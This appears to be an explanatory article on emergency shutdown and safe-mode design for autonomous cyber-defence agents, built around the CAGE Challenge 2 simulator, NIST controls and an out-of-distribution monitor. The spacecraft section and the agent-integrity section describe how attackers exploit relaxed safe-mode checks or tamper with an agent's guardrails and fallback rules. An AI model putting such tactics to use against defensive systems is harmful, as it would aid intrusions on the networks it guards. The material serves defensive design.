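# Emergency shutdown and safe mode for autonomous cyber-defence agents

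## Autonomous cyber-defence agents and the meanings of shutdown

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions in a computer network by itself. It reads alerts and logs, estimates which machines an intruder has reached, and then acts, for instance by deleting a malicious program or reinstalling a machine from a clean copy. Most security products only detect intrusions. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) called the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher" because it also plans a response of several steps and then the repair. Kott leaves people out of these decisions because there are too few experts to guard every system, and because malware can cut or fake the connection to a remote monitoring centre, so outside help may never arrive.

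Security teams already automate some responses with playbooks, fixed scripts that isolate or reinstall a machine when they detect a known signature, without human involvement. But in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Almost everything known about learned defenders therefore comes from simulators and small test networks.

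An autonomous cyber-defence agent may face an unmitigable threat, which is an attack that, as far as the agent can tell, none of its ordinary responses can stop in time. The usual proposal is that the agent then falls back to a safe state, a condition chosen in advance that limits further harm and allows recovery. People tend to call this "shutdown", but they use the word for quite different acts.

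### The running example: CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE Challenge 2 was a public competition to build the best automatic defender for a small simulated network. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* (2022) gave entrants from 1 April to 11 July 2022 to send in their software. The *CAGE Challenge* page of TTCP, a defence research partnership among Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, lists a team called CardiffUni as the winner. The game runs in a simulator named CybORG, and researchers have kept using it since.

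The organisers described the set-up in detail: Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defender the job of supporting operations in a factory. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets, and Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, list them by name:

- The user subnet holds five ordinary machines, User0 to User4.
- The enterprise subnet holds three servers, Ent0 to Ent2, and a host called Defender, from which the agent works.
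- The operational subnet holds three hosts, Op_host0 to Op_host2, and the operational server, Op_Server, which the factory cannot do without.

Each episode starts with the attacker already holding root access (full administrative control) on User0, and the defender can never remove that access.

Every turn, the defender receives a summary of the network. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four show the kind of activity on the host, and the other two show how badly the attacker has compromised it. The summary is unreliable. Simulated office workers set off false alarms, and Emerson and colleagues found bugs that hid some real intrusions from the defender.

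The defender then picks one action:

- Monitor sweeps the whole network for suspicious activity.
- Analyze examines one host closely.
- Deploy Decoy puts a fake service on a host. This takes the defender one turn and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's.
- Remove throws the attacker off a host, but fails once the attacker has root access there.
- Restore returns a host to a known good condition and evicts the attacker even from root.

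The agent can also do nothing, an action called Sleep. Kiely and colleagues count 145 possible choices. Analyze, Remove, Restore and eight types of decoy make eleven actions, each of which can target any of 13 hosts, giving 143 choices. Monitor and Sleep, which need no target, bring the total to 145. None of these choices isolates a host, cuts a link between subnets or switches a machine off. Scores from CAGE Challenge 2 therefore cannot show how well an emergency shutdown works unless someone first adds that action to the simulator.

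The attacker follows a fixed sequence of steps. It finds the hosts on a subnet, finds the services running on one of them, exploits a weakness, gains root access and, on the operational server (Op_Server), disrupts the service. The organisers supplied two standard attackers that follow this sequence. B_line starts with full information about the network and takes the shortest route to Op_Server, while Meander starts with no information and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving on to the next subnet.

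Scoring works by penalties, charged every turn:

penalty = 0.1 × H + 1 × S + 1 × R + 10 × I

H is the number of user and operational hosts on which the attacker has root access, leaving out User0. S is the number of servers in the same condition. R is 1 if the defender used Restore that turn, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. A perfect game scores zero and every other score is negative. The weights make some decisions easy. Restoring a server costs 1 and saves 1 on every later turn that the attacker stays off it, so it pays for itself almost at once, while restoring a user machine takes ten turns to earn back its cost. (In the original code the arithmetic was less tidy, since Emerson and colleagues found that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty.)

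The best entries did well at this. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, took second place with an agent that pooled the votes of many trained neural networks. It lost only 11.5 points on average over 100 turns against B_line. The team then tested its agents on altered computer networks and, separately, against an unfamiliar attacker. All the agents did worse in both tests, even though the new attacker was less efficient than the ones used in training. An agent that performs very well against familiar attacks can therefore still need a fallback.

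### Behaviour trees

Later sections express that fallback as part of a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that decides what an agent does. Game programmers invented behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists then adopted them. The standard textbook is Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*.

Control passes from the root of the tree down through its branches at regular intervals, and each pass is called a tick. A node acts only when a tick reaches it, and it then returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success, Failure or Running. Running means that the work is still under way.

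The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. A condition checks whether something is true and returns only Success or Failure. An action carries out a command and returns Success, Failure or Running. The nodes above the leaves control which of them run. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and continues only while each one succeeds, so it suits steps that must all happen. A fallback node also runs its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running, so it suits a list of alternatives in order of preference.

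A toy defender for the factory network has a sequence node at its root. The root's left child is a fallback node, and its right child is the action "deploy a decoy". The fallback node's children are the condition "all servers are clean" and the action "restore the server".

While the servers look clean, the condition succeeds, so the fallback node succeeds without starting "restore the server", and the sequence node moves on to the decoy. When an alert comes in from Ent1, the condition fails on the next tick, so the fallback node tries its second child and the restoration begins. If the restoration takes several ticks, the fallback node returns Running until it finishes, the sequence node passes Running upward, and no tick reaches the decoy action. Once Ent1 is clean, the condition succeeds again and the agent goes back to laying decoys.

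The tree interrupts the decoys without a special instruction, because it checks the leftmost conditions again on every tick. Colledanchise and Ögren list this quick reaction to change as one of the method's two main attractions. The other is modularity, which lets a designer add a branch without rewriting the rest. Both matter for an emergency branch, which detects an emergency and brings about the safe state.

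### Three things called shutdown

An agent halt suspends the defence agent while the network keeps running, which makes sense when the agent is the problem. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a hypothetical case on a battlefield network. An agent named Blue-17 asks its peers for advice, gets a reply from Blue-23 with an invalid signature, and concludes that an enemy has taken Blue-23 over. Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23's code and overwrites it with a fresh copy of its own. Nothing in the scenario switches off the device that Blue-23 was guarding.

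Isolating or stopping part of the network is different from stopping the agent. In the factory, an operator or an agent might cut the user subnet off from the enterprise subnet. If the attacker, B_line, is still on the user machines, it is stuck there, and production can probably continue. If it has already reached Op_Server, the cut comes too late because B_line is past it.

Stopping the whole service means switching off Op_Server, which also stops the factory operations that the network exists to support. The attacker can no longer disrupt the server, but the shutdown itself produces nearly the outcome the attacker wanted.

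From here on, "emergency shutdown" refers to both of these measures against the network, but not to an agent halt. "Safe mode" is milder and means continued operation with restricted functions or authority. The claims about the factory in the last two paragraphs are design reasoning, since the simulator has no action for either measure.

An agent halt, on the other hand, has a fairly good stand-in. To give entrants a floor for their scores, the organisers ran a defender that chose Sleep on every turn. Nobody meant this as a test of shutdown, but a defender that only sleeps is in the same position as one that an operator halted before the first turn. Wolk and colleagues reprinted the averages, and some of them appear here next to those of their own best agent:

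| Defender | B_line, 30 turns | B_line, 50 turns | B_line, 100 turns | Meander, 30 turns | Meander, 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps throughout | −218.65 | −480.17 | −1,134.03 | −39.31 | −972.43 |
| Acts at random | −154.06 | −347.10 | −726.92 | −33.43 | −566.41 |
| Uses only Restore | −58.33 | −93.05 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −192.63 |
| Best agent of Wolk and colleagues | −3.44 | −6.07 | −11.50 | −6.46 | −19.45 |

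With the agent asleep, B_line does about a hundred times the damage that it does against the trained defender. Going from 50 turns to 100 adds 653.86 points of loss, or about 13.1 a turn, and going from 30 to 50 adds loss at the same rate. Ten of the 13.1 points are the penalty for disrupting Op_Server, and the other 3.1 would fit the attacker controlling three servers and one user machine. The attacker therefore seems to control everything on its route by turn 30 or earlier, and it keeps doing the same damage each turn because halting the agent left nothing in the network trying to evict it. Even a defender that picks its actions at random loses less than a halted one.

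The one exception in the table is the 30-turn game against Meander, where the defender that only restores machines loses 44.29 points and the sleeping one loses 39.31. Meander is slow and the game is short, so the repairs lose more points than they save. Over 100 turns, the restoring defender loses 192.63 points and the sleeping one loses 972.43. Halting an overactive agent can therefore be the better choice for a while, provided that the attack is slow and someone else takes over before it gets far.

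### Where the idea came from

The idea of a last resort for cyber-defence agents is older than the CAGE challenges. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018) presents the discussions from a workshop on autonomous cyber-defence agents that a NATO research group held in Prague in October 2017. In the chapter on how an agent should plan, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron proposed a sequence of methods, in which the agent moves to the next method whenever the current one yields no acceptable decision.

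The agent first compares what it sees with patterns it learned before deployment. If none fits well enough, it uses machine learning on the spot, provided it has the time and power. Next it asks a human operator, unless it cannot reach one or cannot wait for an answer. It then tries to predict how the attacker would respond to each possible move, looking a few moves ahead. If all these steps fail, it enters a fail-safe state.

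Blakely and Theron left open whether an agent in that state should take no action, accept an action it trusts less than usual, terminate, return home or destroy itself. They held that no single answer suits every case, so developers must load fail-safe behaviour that matches the mission before deployment. An agent on a drone, for example, may be able to fly home, but an agent guarding a factory server has no equivalent option. Loading the behaviour in advance also means the agent does not have to devise a response just after its other methods have failed.

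Another chapter of the same report, by Nathaniel Evans, lists the strictest protective measures open to an agent as shutting down processes, shutting down a whole computer, or disconnecting it from its networks. The meaning of shutdown was therefore ambiguous early on, since Evans's measures act on the machines while Blakely and Theron's options mostly concern the agent itself. Neither chapter says when the agent should go from one to the other. Kott's 2023 overview gives the fail-safe idea a single sentence, which allows that safety may, in exceptional cases, require the agent to contact a human controller, activate a fail-safe mode or even self-destruct.

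The specific proposal for an emergency shutdown inside a behaviour tree comes from a Vanderbilt University team that builds defence agents for CAGE Challenge 2, sponsored by the US National Security Agency. The team hoped to automate responses such as isolating compromised components, resetting them to known secure states and switching to failover (standby) configurations, according to Vanderbilt's project page, *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-defense*. The lead researcher, Xenofon Koutsoukos, presented the work at a kick-off meeting on 11 January 2024. One slide of the talk, Koutsoukos (2024), *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*, is headed "Extending EBT Agents using ChatGPT", where EBT stands for evolving behaviour tree, the team's name for a behaviour tree with trained components. The slide lists four possible additions: threat detection, risk assessment, compliance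 with security policy, and an emergency shutdown or safe mode for "a severe threat that cannot be mitigated through standard responses".

The heading suggests that ChatGPT supplied the list, and the preceding slide shows the team asking ChatGPT about the existing tree. The shutdown entry is a one-sentence suggestion. The slides give no trigger, safe state, place in the tree or test for it, so it can't be cited as a tested design. They also list "emergency shutdown" and "safe mode" together as if a designer could use either, although the first stops machines and the second keeps them working under restrictions.

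The tree that Potteiger and colleagues published later in 2024 has no shutdown behaviour, and its strongest measure is to restore a single host. Work since then has come closer to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and the tree reproduced in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) has an action called GetSafeAction! that restores the system to a safe state.

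## Choosing the state to fall back to

The Vanderbilt slide does not specify what state the network should end up in. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) lets a contingency plan include an orderly reduction in service, a full shutdown, a return to manual control or a special mode for working under attack. There are about seven options for a cyber-defence agent. Comparing them relies mostly on design reasoning, because the published agents go no further than restoring a host.

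### From advice to power-off

The mildest fallback is to let the agent only advise. It keeps watching the network and recommending actions, but a person has to carry them out. This stops the agent from acting on its mistakes but does nothing to stop the attacker, so the damage depends on how quickly people respond. If nobody does, the network is as badly off as it was with the sleeping defender, which takes no action. Changing one setting lets the agent act again. This state suits cases where people doubt the agent more than they fear the attack, such as just after a faulty update.

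A designer could instead leave the agent in charge but restrict its actions, such as by forbidding it to touch Op_Server. This limits the damage a confused or hijacked agent can do. It can also cripple the defence, since an agent that may not use Restore cannot remove an attacker with root access. The Restore-only baseline from CAGE Challenge 2 gives a rough idea of how a restricted agent performs. Over 100 turns against B_line, it lost a sixth as much as the sleeping defender, so a crude defender is a much better fallback than none. NIST's control CP-13 similarly calls for an alternative security mechanism when the main one is unavailable or compromised, and allows for the substitute to be less effective. Lifting the restriction takes moments, but the attacker keeps any machines it took in the meantime.

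Restoring a host evicts the attacker from that machine, even one with root access. The machine is out of use during the restore, and it permanently loses any data newer than the last backup, along with traces in memory that investigators might want. In control CP-10(4), NIST calls for restoring from a copy that is under configuration control and protected against tampering. Without that protection, an attacker who altered the copy would regain access with every restore.

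Restoring hosts is a fallback only when the agent restores many of them together. Published agents already restore single hosts routinely, and a threat that can be stopped that way is not unmitigable. CAGE Challenge 2 allows one action a turn, so restoring the three enterprise servers takes three turns, and an attacker working from User0 may be back on the first server by the time the agent reaches the third.

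Isolating a host cuts its network connections but leaves it switched on. The attacker can no longer control the machine or use it to reach others, and the evidence in memory survives. Malware that needs no instructions keeps running, so isolation won't stop ransomware that is already encrypting the host's files. Other machines also lose whatever they needed from that host. Isolation is easy to reverse if the agent kept a management connection open; otherwise someone has to go to the machine in person. NIST covers isolation under IR-4(2), where it mentions changes to router rules, access lists and firewall filters, and tells organisations to set a deadline for the change to take effect.

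Isolating User0, the office machine where the attacker has a permanent foothold, would protect the factory better than any action the game offers. If the agent isolated it on the first turn, the attacker could not make the agent lose any points. A real defender seldom knows the point of entry so exactly.

Cutting off a whole segment stops all traffic across its boundary, including any commands to malware inside. It works well only if the segment can run alone, which engineers have to check beforehand because outside dependencies are easy to miss. For example, a segment that sets its clocks from an outside server may start to fail a while after the cut, as the clocks drift. NIST notes under SC-45 that badly synchronised clocks can cause a denial of service or let expired credentials through. The cut also stops remote maintenance, central monitoring and the flow of orders and data. Reconnecting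 is technically simple, but it is safe only once both sides are clean.

Cutting off the operational subnet causes a worse problem in the factory. The agent works from the Defender host in the enterprise subnet, so it loses access to the machines that matter most. If the attacker is already in the operational subnet, nothing there can evict it. Either the subnet has to be cut off before the attacker reaches it, or it needs a small defender of its own.

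Stopping a service ends one program and leaves the rest of the machine running. This keeps the attacker from exploiting a weakness in that program, but it does little against an attacker with root access, who can start the program again. The service becomes unavailable, and any work in progress is lost. For systems that process transactions, NIST asks for a way to recover the transactions (CP-10(2)), such as a journal of recent changes. Restarting the program usually restores the service. A remote-login service that nobody needs during an attack is a good candidate for stopping, but the main service on Op_Server is not, since the attacker was trying to disrupt it anyway.

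Powering down a machine stops everything on it, including malware halfway through wiping a disk. It also stops the security tools and erases the contents of memory. Recovery may have to wait for someone to turn the machine on by hand, and any malware in the start-up process will run again when the machine restarts.

This order holds only for measures taken on the same machine. Isolating Op_Server would hurt the factory far more than powering down all five user machines, so a designer has to choose the measure and the machine together.

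### What the standards require

Four of NIST's controls bear directly on the choice. Each is a short requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in:

- CP-12 (safe mode): when the system detects certain conditions, it enters a safe mode with certain restrictions. The organisation specifies both. NIST's examples are military operations, civilian spaceflight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, and the switch may be automatic or manual.
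- IR-4(5) (automatic disabling of the system): the organisation sets up a configurable means of disabling the system automatically when it detects specified security violations. These include attacks that have corrupted the system or stolen information, and serious software errors that could endanger people.
- SC-24 (fail in known state): when specified components fail in specified ways, the system goes to a known state and preserves specified information about the state it was in, so that it can restart with less disruption.
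- SI-17 (fail-safe procedures): the organisation lists failure conditions and a procedure for each. Loss of communication between critical components is one such condition. The procedure can include alerting operators, restarting the system, shutting down processes or doing nothing.

None of the four controls specifies a safe state. An organisation could list "do nothing" as its response to a lost connection and still satisfy SI-17. The controls don't allow improvised responses, which fits Blakely and Theron's argument for loading fail-safe behaviour before deployment. The controls also treat safe mode (CP-12) and shutdown (IR-4(5)) as separate measures, unlike the Vanderbilt slide.

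In IR-4(5), NIST warns that organisations should consider whether automatic disabling conflicts with their requirements for continuity of operations. It repeats the warning in the entries on contingency plans (CP-2) and on continuity during incidents (IR-4(3)). A contingency plan under CP-2 has to address how essential functions will continue during a compromise, but automatic disabling shuts the system down when one is detected. An organisation can meet both requirements if something else takes over the work, such as a standby server or staff working by hand. The factory described in CAGE Challenge 2 has one operational server and no standby, so a rule that automatically disabled Op_Server would breach any serious continuity plan. NIST gives no rule for deciding which requirement takes priority.

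The requirements are firmer for operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact and recommends a baseline set of controls for each level. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) adds SI-17 to all three baselines and extends SC-24, already in the high baseline, to the moderate one. It also adds to all three a control for disconnecting remote access, provided this does not affect OT operations. That condition is a useful test for any measure an agent might take at the edge of a plant's network.

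IEC 62443-3-3, the international standard for industrial control system security, covers the physical side more directly. Requirement SR 3.6 requires a control system to be able to set its outputs, the signals it sends to equipment such as valves and motors, to a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. It can remove power from an output, hold its last good value, or set it to a value fixed in advance. An enhancement to requirement SR 5.2 covers "island mode", in which the control system blocks all communication across its own boundary. This is the standard's version of cutting off a segment. If the controllers inside the island stop working properly, the equipment follows the predetermined outputs.

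### Processes with no harmless "off"

"Off" is a safe state for an office computer, but not always for physical equipment. NIST gives the example of a valve that fails in the closed position and so interferes with cooling.

If a tank holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, its cooling-water valve should fail open while the reaction runs, because closing it lets the tank overheat. When the plant is down for maintenance and someone has opened the pipe, the valve should fail closed, or water pours onto the floor. Holding the last value works while the process is steady, but if the attack comes while a pump is filling the tank, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

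The safe state depends on what the plant is doing. NIST's guide tells organisations to choose the failure state based on the equipment's function and operating environment, and to consider people, machinery and the natural surroundings. An agent therefore needs a stored list of operating situations, with a safe state for each, and a reliable way to tell which situation applies. Process engineers have to write that list, because a security team could easily pick a state that stops the intruder but ruins the equipment.

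The guide also notes that mechanical and analogue devices can provide the fail-safe. A spring that pushes a valve open when the power fails will do so whatever an attacker has done to the software. The guide adds that the information preserved under SC-24 has to match the physical plant. If a controller restarts with a record that the valve is open when it is shut, its next command may be dangerous. Even an ordinary restart can be unacceptable in OT for operational reasons, so "restore the host", a minor action in CAGE Challenge 2, may be a severe measure in a real plant.

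### Spacecraft and the misuse of safe mode

Switching off a spacecraft is not safe either, because it has to keep its batteries charged, its temperature within limits and its radio receiving, and nobody can visit it to switch it back on. Spacecraft therefore have a safe mode, in which they typically turn towards the sun, shut down nonessential equipment and send data to Earth slowly while engineers work out what went wrong.

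Designers built these modes to handle broken parts, and an intruder can exploit that. SPARTA, a catalogue of spacecraft attacks and defences from the US non-profit Aerospace Corporation, explains how. When a part has failed, the most urgent need is for commands from the ground to get through, so many designs switch on backup receivers in safe mode, accept a wider range of commands, and relax the checks that reject old or repeated messages. Some also let the craft bypass encryption. These measures are sensible if only the operators are sending commands.

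An attacker first studies which readings trigger the craft's safe mode, how long they must last, and what changes afterwards. It can then wait for a real fault, watching for signs such as a slower data rate, emergency requests for antenna time or a public notice of an anomaly. It can also trigger safe mode deliberately by causing a series of events that each look harmless but together cross the threshold. Once the craft is in safe mode, the attacker sends commands that resemble repair work. Operators expect repairs at that point, and they have less data than usual for spotting anything wrong. SPARTA's entries describe what designs allow, not how often real attacks occur, so they support a design rule better than an estimate of the risk.

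SPARTA specifies a separate "cyber-safe mode" for attacks, which the spacecraft may enter on its own or on an authorised command from the ground. In this mode, the spacecraft stops nonessential functions, keeps authentication and encryption on, and runs from a trusted copy of its software and settings, known as a gold image. It then tries, with or without help from the ground, to rebuild what the attack damaged and return to its full mission, or as much of it as the surviving equipment allows.

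The gold image's location matters as much as its contents. SPARTA requires hardware protection that prevents the normal flight software and ordinary commands from changing it. According to other SPARTA entries, destructive malware may erase gold images so that the craft enters safe mode with no way to recover, and malware in the start-up process can make a recovery mode load the attacker's code. An earlier version of the cyber-safe mode entry required an image that nobody could modify. The current one permits updates through a separate, authorised process that always keeps a trusted version to return to. This seems better, because flaws discovered after launch can't be fixed in an image that nobody can change.

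SPARTA also lists things to watch for while a spacecraft is in safe mode, including commands that should not run in that mode, commands from an unauthorised ground station, a security feature that has switched off, and an order to leave safe mode at an unexpected time. Defenders of ordinary networks could watch for close equivalents of all four.

The weaknesses carry over too. A company in an emergency may open a shared administrator account, turn off logging to save capacity, or let a supplier in through a remote connection that is normally closed. A firewall may let everything through when it fails; NIST's OT guide leaves organisations to choose between that and blocking everything. A cyber-defence agent's safe mode should keep logins, encryption and logging at full strength, and it should load its rules from storage that the agent's everyday software cannot write to. In the factory, the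 agent's host is in the enterprise subnet, on the attacker's way to Op_Server. Without that separation, an attacker who took over the host could rewrite the fallback before anyone needed it.

Under another of SPARTA's rules, a spacecraft's automatic responses to intrusion must be compatible with the system that handles its faults, and the craft must not carry out an incompatible response by itself. The rule also suits a factory, where the counterpart of the fault-handling system is the equipment that keeps the process physically safe. If isolating a server would cut that equipment off from the data it needs, the agent should not be able to isolate the server without a person's agreement.

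### Safe states for the factory

The table below is the author's illustration of what these choices might be for the running example. It is not based on simulator scores, because the simulator has no isolation or shutdown actions and does not model the factory's physical process. The author assumes that the operational subnet can run alone for some hours and that staff on site can control the equipment by hand.

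| Subnet | Situation | Safe state | Main cost | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Attacker on any user machine | Cut the subnet off from the enterprise servers and leave the machines on | Office staff lose access to the servers | Restore User1 to User4, keep User0 isolated, then reconnect |
| Enterprise | Attacker on one or more servers | Keep the Defender host running and limit the agent to Monitor, Analyze and Restore | Weaker defence, with servers out of use in turn | Lift the limits once all the servers are clean |
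| Operational | Production running, attacker not yet inside | Island mode, with Op_Server still working | No remote support, and no help from the agent | Reopen the link once the enterprise subnet is clean |
| Operational | Production running, attacker on Op_Server | Staff take manual control, then isolate and restore Op_Server | Slower production or a controlled stop | Check the server's records against the equipment, then return control to it |
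| Operational | Production already stopped and equipment safe to leave idle | Stop the service on Op_Server and isolate all four hosts | Production resumes later than planned | Restore and test the hosts before restarting |

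## Recognising a threat the agent cannot mitigate

An agent cannot test directly whether a threat is unmitigable, because it would have to know how every response it hasn't tried yet would turn out. It can only look for signs. Five seem worth checking:

- Every response has failed or run out of time.
- The attacker keeps retaking a host after the agent restores it.
- The attack will reach a critical asset before any response can finish.
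- The agent can no longer trust its sensors or its own code.
- The situation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the agent's training data.

Of these five, only OOD has a monitor that its designers built into a behaviour tree and tested in CAGE Challenge 2. The other four are supported mostly by design reasoning.

### Responses that fail

To check that every response has failed, the software needs a list of the responses that suit the situation, the result of each attempt, and a deadline after which a stuck action counts as a failure. The list has to be specific because Remove, for example, always fails once the attacker has root access. When it fails, the software has reason to try Restore but no evidence that the attacker is unusually strong.

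Checking whether a response worked also takes effort. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, formally modelled the rules of the game. After the defender uses Remove on a compromised host, the host gives the same reading whether or not the attacker has gone. The agent must use another turn on Analyze to learn the result; otherwise, it may count a success as a failure.

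This check gives the wrong result when the agent's tools are broken. Emerson and colleagues found that several of the defender's actions in the original simulator did not work as intended, so an agent could fail at everything it tried against an ordinary attacker. A real agent has the same problem if its administrator password has expired. One remedy is to try the failed action on a healthy spare machine. If it fails there too, the tool is at fault.

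To recognise an attacker who keeps coming back, the agent needs to count, over a fixed period, the confirmed compromises on each host that follow a restore it verified. It also needs to know how the hosts connect, because the attacker may be returning from a neighbouring one. In Le and Stadler's model, root access on User3 or User4 exposes Ent0, root access on User1 or User2 exposes Ent1, and root access on Ent2 exposes Op_Server. If the attacker keeps retaking Ent0, the agent should restore User3 and User4 before it concludes that restoring doesn't work. If the attacker still returns, the cause is probably a corrupted backup or a route the agent doesn't know about, and more restores won't help.

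The count of failed restores is misleading on User0, because the defender can never evict the attacker from that host. Kiely and colleagues included a third attacker in the challenge that does nothing, to test whether defenders recognise the absence of a threat. An agent that counted failed restores on User0 could declare an emergency even against this attacker. The designer can exempt such hosts from the count, but each exemption gives a real attacker a host where it can remain unnoticed.

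### Running out of time

The third check compares two durations. The condition holds when

attacker's remaining steps × time per step < time the response needs + safety margin

In Le and Stadler's model, an attacker with root access on Ent2 needs four more steps to disrupt Op_Server: scan it, exploit a weakness, gain root access and interrupt the service. Each step takes one turn, as does Restore, so the simulated defender nearly always has time to act. In a real network, the attacker may need only minutes while reinstalling a server takes an hour, so recognising a threat the agent cannot mitigate matters far more there.

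The main difficulty is locating the attacker. Le and Stadler's model has around 10^39 possible states, too many to track exactly, so they used a particle filter. The filter keeps a collection of guesses about the state of the whole network. Each turn, it picks guesses at random, simulates the defender's latest action on each, and keeps the resulting states that match the observation the defender received.

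Their defender, which used these guesses, lost an average of 11.56 points over 100 turns against Meander, compared with 16.6 for the winning CardiffUni entry. They used the filter to choose ordinary actions, not to detect emergencies. But this trigger requires an estimate of the probability that the attacker is on Ent2, and the share of guesses that place it there provides one.

The filter's accuracy depends on its simulator. If no guess can reproduce the real observation, the published procedure never stops searching. A working agent would need a limit on the search, and reaching that limit would be a useful warning that the model no longer fits the network.

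The time check gives the wrong result when harmless work resembles a fast attack. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing cyber-defence agents, describes a hypothetical agent that sees a critical server renaming files in bulk. The agent mistakes this for ransomware, isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service account. The renaming was an approved migration, but nobody had given the agent the schedule of planned changes. The framework restricts the agent to giving advice when that schedule is missing or out of date. This seems right, although an attacker who can edit the schedule can make an attack look like planned work.

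### Sensors and code that the agent can't trust

An agent that reads false data or runs altered code may miss all the other signs, and Kang and colleagues warn that an attacker may also target the logs and guardrails. The evidence therefore has to come from outside the agent. A separate machine can check the signatures on the agent's code and policy files and request a recent attestation, which is a signed report of the software a machine is running. It can also compare sensors that don't depend on one another, or create a harmless test event and check whether the agent reports it.

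In *SecODD*, the agent's authority can depend on whether an update fails an integrity check and on the age of the last attestation. In one example, the agent can temporarily isolate a production machine that would otherwise be off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and the attestation is fresh.

These checks can falsely indicate tampering during routine maintenance if an update reaches the agent before the new signature reaches the checker. Missing a real attack is worse, and this happens when an attacker feeds plausible false readings to intact software, because every signature is still valid. A bad signature is evidence about the agent, not the rest of the network, so it mainly justifies halting the agent or limiting it to giving advice.

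### The out-of-distribution monitor

The OOD monitor comes from three members of the Vanderbilt team, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, who posted *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* in December 2024. It works as follows:

1. **Recording.** The researchers ran their trained defender against one attacker and stored every transition, meaning the state of the network, the defender's action and the state that followed. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps for each attacker, or about a million transitions. This took almost 27 hours per attacker.
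2. **Building the model.** They turned the recordings into a probabilistic neural network, with one node for each recorded transition and one output for each distinct state. Given a state and an action, the network activates the recordings that match both, and these lead to every state that has followed in the past. The usual design has a final layer that picks a single answer. The researchers left it out because they wanted all the possible next states. Training took about four minutes, and each attacker has its own network.
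3. **Setting a threshold.** The designer chooses a number, ρ, as the probability that a transition must exceed to count as familiar.
4. **Testing at runtime.** On every tick, the monitor looks up the previous state and action. If the current state is among the possible next states and its probability is greater than ρ, the transition is in-distribution. Otherwise it is OOD.

The model works much like a lookup table. It doesn't measure how similar two states are, so it treats a state that differs from a recorded one by a single bit the same as one that differs by forty. The method is practical in CAGE Challenge 2 because the game reaches only a small fraction of the states that 52 bits could describe. A company network with thousands of machines would rarely repeat a state exactly.

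The researchers then ran 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. A single OOD transition was enough to flag a whole episode.

| Threshold ρ | Meander episodes flagged | B_line episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These were the same attackers as in the recordings, so nothing new was going on in any of the episodes.

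Raising ρ from 0 to 0.00001 matters because the recordings contain a million transitions. At ρ = 0, a transition passes if it appears once. At ρ = 0.00001, it must appear more than 10 times, since 0.00001 of a million is 10. Many rare but normal transitions therefore fail.

Each episode has 100 steps, so if 1.5% of steps are rare in this sense and they occur independently, 78% of episodes will contain at least one, which is close to the B_line result. At 7%, almost every episode will contain one, as happens with Meander, whose behaviour is more random.

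This explanation assumes that a transition's probability is its share of all the recordings. The paper gives no formula, and its wording is inconsistent. The formal definition refers to how often the transition occurs in the training data, which suggests this reading. A later passage instead makes the probability conditional on the previous state and action. In that case, if a state and action appear 200 times and lead to a certain result once, that result has a probability of 0.005.

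At ρ = 0.00001, a recorded transition could fail the conditional version only if its starting state and action appeared together at least 100,000 times, and a million recordings can contain at most ten such pairs. It's hard to see how so few pairs could flag every Meander episode, so the results fit the share version much better.

If so, the threshold does not distinguish a rare situation from a surprising result. Suppose that a certain state and action appear five times in the recordings and always lead to the same result. That result is completely predictable, but the monitor flags it at ρ = 0.00001 because its share is 0.000005.

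The definition also mistakenly calls a transition OOD only when its probability is less than ρ. No probability is less than 0, so at ρ = 0 the monitor could never flag anything. The algorithm flags probabilities less than or equal to ρ, and the experiments must have followed it, since the monitor flagged 16 episodes at ρ = 0. A monitor built from the definition alone will never raise an alarm at this recommended setting.

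The researchers used ρ = 0 for the rest of their experiments. At that setting the monitor checks only whether a transition has ever occurred in the recordings, so the number of alarms depends heavily on how much was recorded. In a January 2025 talk, Koutsoukos gave results for a monitor built from 1,000 episodes, apparently at the same threshold. It flagged 13 B_line episodes and 128 Meander episodes out of 1,000. Ten times as much data cut these to 1 and 15, so gaps in the recordings had caused most of the smaller monitor's alarms.

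### Unfamiliar does not mean unmitigable

The monitor does detect real changes. When the attacker switched from Meander to B_line partway through an episode, the monitor raised the alarm on the next step. When the researchers removed the agent's policy and recordings for B_line, making the attack unknown to it, the switch produced many more OOD transitions per episode than a switch to a known attack.

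But in the known case the agent already had a good policy for B_line. It restored the affected host, changed policy and carried on. The alarm was correct, but the agent could handle the threat.

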